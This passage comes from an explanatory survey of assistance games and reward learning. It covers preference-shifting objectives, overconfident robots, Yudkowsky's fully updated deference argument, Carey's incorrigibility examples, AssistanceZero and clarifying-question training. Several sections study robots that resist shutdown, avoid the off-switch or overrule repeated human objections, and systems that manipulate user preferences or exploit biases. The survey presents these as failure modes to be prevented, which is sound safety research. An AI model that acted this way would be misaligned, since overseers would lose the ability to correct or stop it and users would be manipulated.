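This differs from rigging an answer. When the robot hides the cherries, Alice says "apple" but may still want cherry, and a robot with a correct model accounts for this. Bob actually comes to want conspiracy theories, so even a perfectly accurate belief about his present θ does not protect him. The designer could include his changing preferences in the state, where the system can predict them, but she would still have to decide which of them to use to score each step.

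Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but keeps him a believer if he starts out as one. If he lost interest on his own, the system would try to win him back. Carroll and colleagues see the same risk in one interpretation of two-stage reward learning. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because by then the user may just repeat the preference that the system has kept in place.

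This objective also doesn't guarantee that the system leaves preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues it on his own. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet, but he then dislikes the life, which scores −10 points per step under his new preferences. The assistant keeps him a poet anyway, because it still scores outcomes by his initial preferences.

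The counterfactual of Armstrong and colleagues suggests another option, which is to use the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This doesn't save the poet, since without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to write. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in all and found problems with each:

| Objective | Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
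| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make him easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those he ends up with | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Those he starts with | He may be locked into them, or unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping him improve them, and can still push him off that course |
| Constrained real-time | His current ones, if the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
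| Myopic | His current ones, looking one step ahead | The AI overlooks long-term harm |
| Privileged | One set that the designer judges correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change him |
| Unambiguously desirable | All those he could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Shortening the planning horizon to one step removes the system's incentive to convert Bob, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards. A one-step planner always shows clickbait, while a planner with a longer horizon would avoid it.

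The last objective in the table is one of their own proposals. It allows the AI to influence someone only if every set of preferences he could come to have rates the result at least as highly as leaving him alone. The aim is to permit the kind of influence people seek from a tutor or a therapist, without requiring the designer to decide in general which influence is legitimate. The objective is useful only to the extent that a person's possible sets of preferences agree. Bob's don't, so the only policy that meets the standard for him is to do nothing.

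## When the agent's model of the human is wrong

In most of the examples so far, the robot started with a sensible belief about what Alice wants and a roughly accurate model of how she behaves. Its deference depended on both. Now suppose the robot is overconfident about the box of papers in the hall. As before, putting the box out is worth +10 if it is clutter and −30 if it isn't, and Alice misjudges the box 5% of the time in either case. The robot is 99% sure that the box is clutter, but half of all boxes like this one hold something important.

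| Chance that the box is clutter | Acting alone | Deferring to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, as the robot believes | **9.6** | 9.39 |
| 50%, the true figure | −10 | **4** |

The robot acts alone to gain 0.21 points but loses 14 because the belief it planned with was wrong, although the planning itself was correct.

Alice may see what is happening and object anyway. One objection lowers the robot's belief that the papers don't matter to 84%, but putting the box out is still worth about 3.6 points, so the robot overrules her. A second, independent objection lowers the belief to 22% and stops the robot. If the robot thought she was wrong 45% of the time, stopping it would take 18 independent objections. If it had ruled out the possibility that the papers matter, no number of objections would stop it.

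### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that even a suitably uncertain AI will stop deferring once it has learned enough, and may resist correction before then. His *Problem of fully updated deference* starts from the hope that uncertainty about its goal could make an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The argument runs as follows:

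1. The AI is unsure which of several reward functions is the right one, and no single outcome does well under all of them.
2. It believes that people know which is right, in the sense that what they do by themselves scores fairly well under the right one.
3. When people move to shut it down, it therefore infers that its current guess is wrong and that they would do better without it. So far, this favours deference.
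4. But if people's behaviour depends on the right reward function, the AI can learn that function by watching them.
5. Having learned it, the AI expects to do better than people would. Staying on to learn is then better than shutting down, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

Suppose Alice wants her garden planted in one of three designs. The right design is worth 10 points if the robot plants it and 6 if she has to do it herself, and a wrong one is worth nothing. The robot starts on the first design and she reaches for the off switch, which rules that design out. Guessing between the other two is worth 5 points on average, and being switched off is worth 6. Staying on, watching her until the answer is clear and then planting is worth 10, minus the points lost to the delay. The robot accepts shutdown only if the delay loses more than 4 points.

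Yudkowsky considers making the AI believe that it cannot learn the answer from people. That belief contradicts the second premise, which gave the AI its reason to defer. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI averages over it and behaves as if it had a fixed reward function, as the mean-reward theorem implies.

### Whether a well-informed agent needs correcting

In the garden example, the robot's resistance gets Alice 10 points instead of 6. Rohin Shah makes a similar argument in reply to Yudkowsky. If the agent's beliefs are sound, by the time it has nothing left to learn, it knows that people dislike being killed and like being happy, and it can safely act on that knowledge. The objection is serious only if the agent's beliefs are wrong.

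Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The article imagines an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only of the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips.

Russell answered that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. Otherwise, it would keep observing and asking permission. He saw little harm in an AI that stays on to observe, if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If observing might do harm, for instance because the machine is blocking a railway line, the AI again has a reason to let people decide. He added that if an AI's goal was slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, it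 would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops investigating. It stops when further evidence isn't worth the time and resources needed to gather it, and then maximises the mean of its remaining belief about human values. He expects that mean to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently write down. A rule that worked would produce an AI that needed no correction, but if the rule contained a mistake, people still couldn't correct the AI.

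Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky makes a strong prediction about every known rule but gives no proof of it in the exchange. Russell's 99.9% assumes that the error has small consequences, but a small error in a formula, such as a missing term for vases, can have large ones. Whoever is right, a robot defers because of its beliefs, so Alice can't rely on its deference to protect her when those beliefs are wrong.

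### Carey's faulty robots

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In its cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) games, a human gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. A safe action is worth 1 point. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it either gains 2 points or loses 50. Only the human knows θ. Nine robots in ten have the correct formula, but the tenth has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ.

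The faulty robot starts with the right belief about θ and can update it from the human's orders, but this doesn't help, because its formula makes the risky action worth either 2 or 54 points, and both are better than 1. In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the pair lose 50 points, which outweighs everything they gain in the other games. Adding a shutdown order changes nothing, since shutting down is worth zero and the faulty robot still expects at least 2 points from carrying on. The theorem from the off-switch game doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot is right about everything except the value of θ.

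Carey next considers a robot with hard-coded obedience to the shutdown order. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. Working robots earn 1 point and faulty ones earn nothing, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the human can shut it down if there is a way round. It expects people to occasionally give random orders, so keeping away is the only reliable way to avoid shutdown.

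The designer could try rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too and nobody benefits. A subtler scheme gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if bypassing shutdown slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if bypassing it slightly increases the reward, for example because the robot can reuse parts of the shutdown mechanism.

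Carey chose these numbers to make the games unwinnable, so these examples prove that such failures are possible but don't indicate how common they are. He argues more broadly that a shutdown button is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on those safeguards. He wants a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and a robot that has no incentive to remove the module even if the robot's reward function or starting belief is wrong.

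*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead replaces the single reward with several ranked ones, so the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards above it. This protects shutdown from errors in the task reward, but designers still have to get the safety rewards right.

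### Obedience and missing features

A robot that obeyed every order, not just the order to shut down, would repeat all of Alice's mistakes. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe as well as less useful, but that machines can also be wrong to refuse.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off in a game with independent steps. The human gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does what it thinks she would prefer. The paper proves that a robot acting on the mean of a correct belief never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. Such a robot follows every order only if the human never makes mistakes. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only correct orders. The more mistakes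 the human made, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, though it also took longer to learn what she wanted.

In the simulations, the human's reward was a weighted sum of ten features, and the robot had to estimate the weights. If the robot's model left out some of these features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

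A robot whose model of human preferences lacks relevant features disobeys some orders because it can't make sense of them. Suppose the robot thinks Alice cares only about how much light the curtains let in, and that she wants either as much as possible or as little as possible. She orders it to leave them half open. Neither preference makes this the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake, however often she repeats it. If its model also included glare, which gets disproportionately worse as the curtains open, half open could be the best choice.

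Milli and colleagues also found an advantage in a simpler robot, which acts on the single value of θ that makes the human's orders most likely. It behaves the same even if it is wrong about how error-prone she is, because changing the assumed error rate multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number and leaves its ranking of actions unchanged. The robot that acts on the mean of its belief is optimal when its model is correct, but a wrong error rate can change its behaviour.

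The cruder robot should also follow a first order whenever some value of θ would justify it. Milli and colleagues used this to detect missing features. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that had been the only order it heard. If it often would not have, its model was probably missing features, so it kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were.

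Carey points out that the test can miss other errors. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions as one, and the human keeps choosing the better of the two. The robot predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test, even though it always carries out the worse action.

### People who are still learning what they like

The human in an assistance game usually knows θ from the start. Real people often have to try something before they know whether they like it, so their early choices can be poor evidence of what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a repeated choice among options of unknown quality. In each round, the human requests an option and the robot decides which one she gets. She then finds out how good it was, while the robot sees only her requests.

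Suppose Alice is used to one tea and tries a new blend that is better on average, but the first cup happens to be bad. She goes back to asking for her usual tea. A robot that assumes she already knows her own tastes concludes that she dislikes the blend and gives her the usual tea from then on. Chan and colleagues proved that a pair like this can settle permanently on the worse option if the human always requests whatever has done best so far and the robot delivers whatever she has requested most often. If the robot occasionally serves the other option, she has the chance to learn that it is better, and in the long run the pair choose the best option almost all the time.

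Chan and colleagues then trained robots to help simulated humans who followed various learning strategies, with four options and 50 rounds. Each round paid either 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward, compared with leaving the human alone:

| Simulated human's strategy | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
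| Repeats a choice that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Chooses each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the human already knew her tastes was worse than no help for four of the five strategies. A robot that recognised she was still learning could also do harm if it assumed the wrong strategy. The human in the first row benefited only from the robot trained on her own strategy. That robot was unusually versatile and also helped the humans in the next three rows.

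The human in the second row, whose strategy is poor for someone working alone, gained the most. The robot can tell from her requests whether the last choice produced a reward, so it can reconstruct every reward she has received. With its help, she did almost as well as the best unassisted strategy.

Seven years later, Chan reviewed the paper and still thought the central idea was sound, since people do often learn their preferences by experience. But he worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting. He also said the paper avoids the hard question of how to build human learning into a practical algorithm, because it finds the policy by running a general-purpose training method with a simulated human. He would have preferred a simple application with data from real people. He thought almost nobody in AI safety had built on the work.

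### Wider beliefs and inferred biases

One remedy is to have the agent consider more hypotheses. According to Rohin Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on AI, the agent should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly. Milli and colleagues' result supports this approach, since a robot whose model had extra features erred towards obedience.

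Shah thinks this could work in principle but may require too much computation, and he doubts it can cope with preferences that change. A small positive probability helps only if evidence arrives before the robot does something irreversible. Considering more reward functions also doesn't correct a wrong model of the human. In the tea example, the robot could consider every possible taste in tea and still misread Alice's requests, because it assumes she has finished learning.

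The agent could instead learn about the person's biases while it helps her. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) keeps a joint belief about a person's goals and biases, and plans for how her responses will change that belief. It mostly gives advice and leaves the decisions to her, so she can ignore the advice if its beliefs are wrong.

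One experiment simulated people planning a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of them had a bias against large changes and refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After more than 11 interactions with a person, an assistant that inferred whether that person had the bias produced better trips than one that assumed everybody had it or one that assumed nobody did.

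In a second test, simulated managers decided how much of each of three products to make while over- or underestimating demand. They scored 185.5 on average with advice and 123.7 without help. A system that knew the true reward function and made every decision itself averaged 187.6.

These assistants' model of the person was correct apart from the unknown goals and biases. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the person has a kind of bias that the model doesn't include, and they acknowledge that nobody is likely to build a perfect model of a human. Advice is also safe only if the person tends to reject bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person's biases could exploit those biases to weaken the person's control.

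More data may not solve the problem either. De Peuter and Kaski cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that an agent can't always infer both a person's goals and her biases from her behaviour. If Alice always takes the cup on the left, she may prefer it or she may take it out of habit. Watching her do it a thousand more times wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

### Helping without inferring a reward

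An assistant could avoid some of these errors by not estimating a reward function at all. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, the influence that her actions have on what happens later. They measure it at each state s by the mutual information

$$I(a_H; s^+ \mid s),$$

where $a_H$ is her action and $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The assistant maximises the discounted total of this quantity.

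Suppose Alice is in a corridor with four locked doors. Whichever handle she tries, she stays in the corridor, so her choice has no influence and the measure is zero. If the robot unlocks all four doors and she is equally likely to choose each, her choice determines which room she enters, and the measure can rise to 2 bits. The robot doesn't need to know why she wants to go into any of them. The same objective gives it a reason to leave the box of papers in the hall, because Alice can choose to keep or recycle the papers only while she still has them.

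Myers and colleagues prove that increasing empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward for the person, assuming that she acts roughly rationally, every state is reachable, the assistant looks far enough ahead, and her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. In their experiments, the method outperformed earlier empowerment methods on simple test problems and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

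The guarantee is an average over many possible goals, so it may not hold for Alice's particular goals. Influence can also be bad for her. If she sometimes knocks a vase off the shelf by accident, she would be grateful to a robot that fastens it in place. But this objective penalizes fastening the vase, because her movements would no longer affect whether it survives. The method therefore replaces the risk of estimating her goals wrongly with the risk that more influence isn't what she needs.

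### Whether two-stage learning suffers less

A two-stage reward learner uses the same candidate reward functions and kind of human model as an assistance agent, so it can make the same mistakes. To test this, Chan and colleagues had a system watch a simulated human make five choices and estimate how good each option was, without helping her. When the system wrongly assumed she already knew her tastes, its estimate was worse for all five learning strategies. For three of them, the system gave the true values a lower probability density than it had before watching her.

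De Peuter and Kaski's production-planning test roughly compared the two designs. A system that watched the manager for ten steps, inferred her goals and then took over scored 165.6. A system that could return control to her whenever it was unsure, which they used to represent earlier assistance methods, scored 163.1. The standard errors were about 9, and the first score came from the best of several switching times, so neither design had a clear advantage.

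The designs do respond differently to an error. In the box example, a two-stage learner in its acting stage puts the box out whenever it is more than 75% sure that the papers are clutter, because it expects no answer from Alice. An assistance-game robot defers to her until it is about 98% sure. It therefore has to be more overconfident than the two-stage learner before Alice loses the protection of her veto.

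On the other hand, an assistance-game robot relies on its human model to predict what feedback it will get as well as to interpret it. In the pie example, a robot that wrongly counts on Alice coming home makes the plain crust and scores 4 points instead of 4.8. This 0.8-point loss is small compared with the 4.2 points the two-stage planner loses if she does come home, but it could be larger with other numbers.

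The assistance-game robot can also distort the evidence it learns from. In the tea example, its help kept Alice from discovering that she liked the new blend, so her later requests seemed to confirm its mistake. A learner that only watched her during a separate first stage would have left her free to try the blend again, and her choices might have become more reliable.

An assistance-game robot is also harder to test in advance, because it forms much of its belief about Alice after it arrives in her home. Engineers would have to test how it learns from many different people, including people who don't fit its human model.

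## Computing the policy and training systems to follow it

The robot in the pie example had three fillings and one question to consider, so its plans fitted in a short table. A real assistant may have to consider millions of possible preferences over a long conversation, and nobody can solve the planning equation exactly at that size. Researchers therefore use approximations and, more recently, have trained neural networks to behave roughly as the exact solution would.

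### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The planner needs a value for every belief the robot might hold. If it rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible beliefs with three drinks, 92,378 with ten, and about 20 million with twenty. The planner also needs a separate set of these values for each state of the kitchen.

The number of plans grows even faster, because each plan has to cover every response Alice might give. If she and the robot have four actions each, a two-step plan specifies the robot's first action and a follow-up to each of her four possible responses. That gives 4 × 4⁴, or 1,024, two-step plans and about 4.4 trillion three-step plans. Standard algorithms discard plans that are never the best choice, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

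These counts treat Alice as part of the environment, but in the full game the planner also has to choose a rule for her. With 64 options at each step, the two-recipe cooking game has about a billion two-step plans.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a planner that no longer has to search over the human's rules. It works backwards from the end of the game, so when it evaluates one of the human's actions, it has already worked out how the robot would respond. Since the human knows θ, the planner can calculate her best action for each θ directly. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory and the new one took 0.16 seconds. The method also works for a human who makes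 mistakes, if her chance of taking each action depends on how much reward she expects from it. But it still has to evaluate every recipe separately, so it can't be used when the recipes are impossible to list.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues designed a much larger game for *AssistanceZero*. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players make things from blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten types of block, including air. The finished house is θ, which only the human can see, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possibilities for it.

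Each player can move, place a block or break one, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. An action that brings the grid closer to the finished house earns a point, and one that takes it further away loses a point. The assistant can't ask questions, so it has to infer the house from what the human builds and breaks.

The researchers first fixed a simulated human and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an assistant to help it. PPO tries out actions and makes the more successful ones more likely, without predicting what will happen next. The resulting assistant built almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know which house the human is building will often place a wrong block even when it guesses reasonably, and the human's actions also change the shared score. The clearest pattern early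 in training is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points.

PPO did slightly better, building about 7% of the house, when the researchers scored the assistant only on its own blocks and gave it an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this scoring no longer solves the assistance game, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place those blocks itself.

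### Predicting the human and searching ahead

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, adapts AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows which position follows each move and what counts as winning. In the building game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the score depends on a house that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to predict both. From the history of play so far, the network produces four outputs:

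- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

The predicted house is the assistant's belief about θ. A full belief would need a probability for every possible house, but the network gives only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers. These numbers can't represent connections between cells, such as the walls being either all wood or all stone. They are still enough to calculate the expected score of the next action, because the game scores each block separately. The network makes a new prediction after every action, so a single stone block in one wall can change what it predicts for the other walls.

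Before each move, the assistant simulates many ways the game could continue:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring actions that the network recommends, that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new grid and the expected score.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not simulated before, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward.
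5. It adds up the rewards along the branch and updates its average for each action on the way.

The expected score in step 3 is

$$\hat R(h, a_H, a_R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

where h is the history before the two actions, h′ is the history after them, and $\hat p$ is the network's prediction of the house. The prediction changes after each simulated action, just as the belief b changes to b′ in the planning equation. If the simulated human breaks a block that the assistant has placed, the assistant's later moves on that branch take the correction into account. The search therefore does plan over future feedback, with a learned prediction in place of Bayes' rule.

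During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations per move. The researchers then adjust the network to recommend the actions the search chose and to predict the actual rewards, houses and human actions. The assistant plays again with the improved network, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

They tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training. The simulated human was a network that imitates real players:

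| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | — |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, with no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

### Choosing a simulated human

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated human may be useless to a real person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They recorded 18 games in which five people built houses, playing half the games alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. They trained two of the models by reinforcement learning to build houses well, without using these recordings. They trained three more to imitate the recordings, one on the games played alone, one on the games with an assistant, and one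 on both. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model and runs a tree search to find actions that are both human-like and high in reward.

The table shows the two reinforcement learning models and, for the other models, the versions that used all the recordings. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the actions of real people building alone, so lower is better.

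| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | — | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reinforcement learning models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model predicted people's actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model predicted actions almost as well as the imitation model and built at nearly the same pace as people.

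The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with the piKL models generally did best, and those trained with the reinforcement learning models did worst. This is further evidence against the common assumption that people act almost optimally. The researchers used the piKL model based on all the recordings for the rest of their experiments.

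### Comparison with imitation, and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others built to resemble existing AI products. For the first, they generated 10,000 games with the imitation model, removed the information about the finished house, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. This assistant works like code autocomplete, acting only when it can predict the user's next action with fairly high confidence. For the second, they fine-tuned this network on recordings of the expert human assistant, which corresponds to the supervised fine-tuning of language models before RLHF.

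With the piKL human, the autocomplete assistant built 2.3% of the house, the fine-tuned one 2.9%, and the AssistanceZero assistant 26%. The AssistanceZero assistant also reduced the number of blocks the human placed or broke from 245 to 179, while the other two reduced it by only four or five.

The comparison does not include RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would have to judge single actions, more than half of which are movements. It is hard to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. So the experiment shows that their assistant beats imitation in this game, but it doesn't directly support the claim that assistance games are better than RLHF.

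Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human, in varying orders and without knowing which assistant they had. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, if it had made the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

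### Where the gains come from

These results show that an assistance game with a vast number of goals can produce a useful assistant, but they don't show how much of its usefulness comes from planning over feedback. The comparison with ordinary PPO can't show this either, because both algorithms were applied to the same problem. PPO also optimizes total reward, and the policy with the highest total reward would take future feedback into account. The 27-point difference must therefore come from how well each algorithm learned. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute it to separating the prediction of the house from the choice of action.

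More practice and better feedback in training might explain much of the AssistanceZero assistant's advantage over the imitation assistant. The imitation assistant learned from simulated games and was then fine-tuned on nine games with a human expert. The AssistanceZero assistant practised for about 8 million steps and could see afterwards which house was right.

Two further tests removed parts of the method. Without a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, the AssistanceZero assistant built nothing useful. The assistant therefore depends on what it learns from the human's earlier actions, but an interleaved reward learner would too. It did just as well without tree search after training, because the network had already learned to recommend what the search would choose.

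A direct test would be to train a second assistant, identical except that its search keeps the same predicted house on every branch, however the simulated human responds. This is the frozen planner from the pie example. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run this test, and there are reasons to expect only a modest difference in their game. The assistant can't ask questions. It can break a wrong block and recover the point it lost, so few early actions limit later ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward a hundred steps away also counts for only 0.6% as much as an immediate one, in games that can last 1,500 steps. The assistant digs out the foundation before it knows much about the rest of the house, but a frozen planner would too, because digging is likely to earn points immediately.

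A game with scarce materials, permanent mistakes and a way to ask questions would be a better test of planning over feedback.

### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close its policy is to the best one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game that a human and an assistant repeat T times. In each round, the human sees her current preference and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

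The policy is hard to compute because the human and the robot have to develop a shared code. Suppose Alice can make one of four gestures at breakfast, and the robot has four possible responses. A gesture is useful only if the robot's response to it suits something she wants. Her policy assigns a gesture to each preference, and the robot's policy assigns a response to each gesture. Even with ten possible preferences, there are about 268 million pairs of policies.

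Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance by "assistance regret", which compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t}, \pi_A^{t}; \theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the human's preference in round t, and $\pi_H^t$ and $\pi_A^t$ are the policies the players used. The regret compares the players' total score with α times the total that the best pair of policies would have earned. The paper's algorithms achieve an α of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 900 points over 1,000 rounds, the regret counts only the shortfall below 569.

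With these algorithms, regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Halving the bound on average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a way to encode assistant policies as strings of human actions, regret grows only as fast as $T^{1/2}$, and four times as many rounds are enough.

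The 63% comes from diminishing returns. Once the players have settled on a few useful gestures, each additional gesture helps with fewer new preferences. Efficient algorithms can approximately solve problems with this structure. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Each player runs a separate algorithm. The human's algorithm computes a good pair of policies from her preferences so far, follows her policy from that pair and rarely changes it. The assistant's algorithm learns which response to each of her actions earns the most reward, and adapts quickly when her policy changes. The proof uses both the stability of her policy and the assistant's ability to adapt.

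Several assumptions separate this result from the household robot:

- The assistant sees the reward after each round. In the 2016 definition of an assistance game, the robot never does.
- The human follows the algorithm that the researchers designed for her. A real person may learn in some other way.
- The sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence what the human comes to want. This rules out cases like Bob and the conspiracy theories.
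- Nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the players have learned. The robot can't ruin a pie at noon by choosing the wrong crust, because each round consists of one action and one response.

The running time also grows polynomially with the number of possible preferences. Computer scientists count polynomial growth as efficient, but the computation is still infeasible when there are $10^{400}$ possible preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to long tasks in which the preference stays the same, where planning over feedback matters most.

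### Why single-reply ratings discourage questions

With language models, the problem of asking questions arises in a much wider range of tasks. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) reported that leading models often answered an ambiguous request by assuming one interpretation. The paper suggested that the cause was the way developers collect ratings for RLHF. Raters usually rank several possible next replies to a conversation without seeing how it would continue.

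Suppose 60% of the people who ask a certain question about "football" mean soccer and 40% mean the American game. An answer about soccer gives 60% of raters what they wanted. A clarifying question gives none of them an answer yet, so raters are likely to prefer the soccer answer. But if the model would answer correctly once the user clarified, asking first would eventually satisfy everyone. In terms of the planning equation, a rating of a single response counts the immediate reward and leaves out the value of what follows. Training on these ratings therefore gives the model little incentive to ask, even if it can detect that the request is ambiguous.

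Zhang and colleagues instead rate a reply by the result of the whole exchange. For each request, they collect the different answers that different people had in mind and simulate one user for each answer. If the model asks a question, each simulated user replies according to what she meant, and the model then gives her a final answer. The score for a question q is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i],$$

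where k is the number of simulated users, $y_i$ is the answer user i wanted and $\hat y_i$ is the one she received. A direct answer gets the share of users who wanted that answer. If a request has three interpretations, a direct answer can score at most 1/3. A question that separates one interpretation from the other two can score 2/3, and one that separates all three can score 1. When a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages unnecessary questions.

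They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preferences based on these scores, then tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. They used a different simulated user for the test so that the models could not do well just by adapting to one simulator. Training on these preferences improved F1, a measure of how well the models' answers matched what the users wanted, by 4–5% compared with training on standard ratings. In a related experiment, the models became 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a question.

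This training resembles an assistance game. The user's intended answer plays the role of θ, and the score is the expected reward of asking, assuming every interpretation is equally likely. But the exchange allows only one question, the model keeps no explicit belief about θ, and asking counts against the model only in a tie. The conversation also ends when the model answers, so the model can't learn from this training that a quick guess followed by a correction is sometimes better than a question.

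### Training on longer conversations

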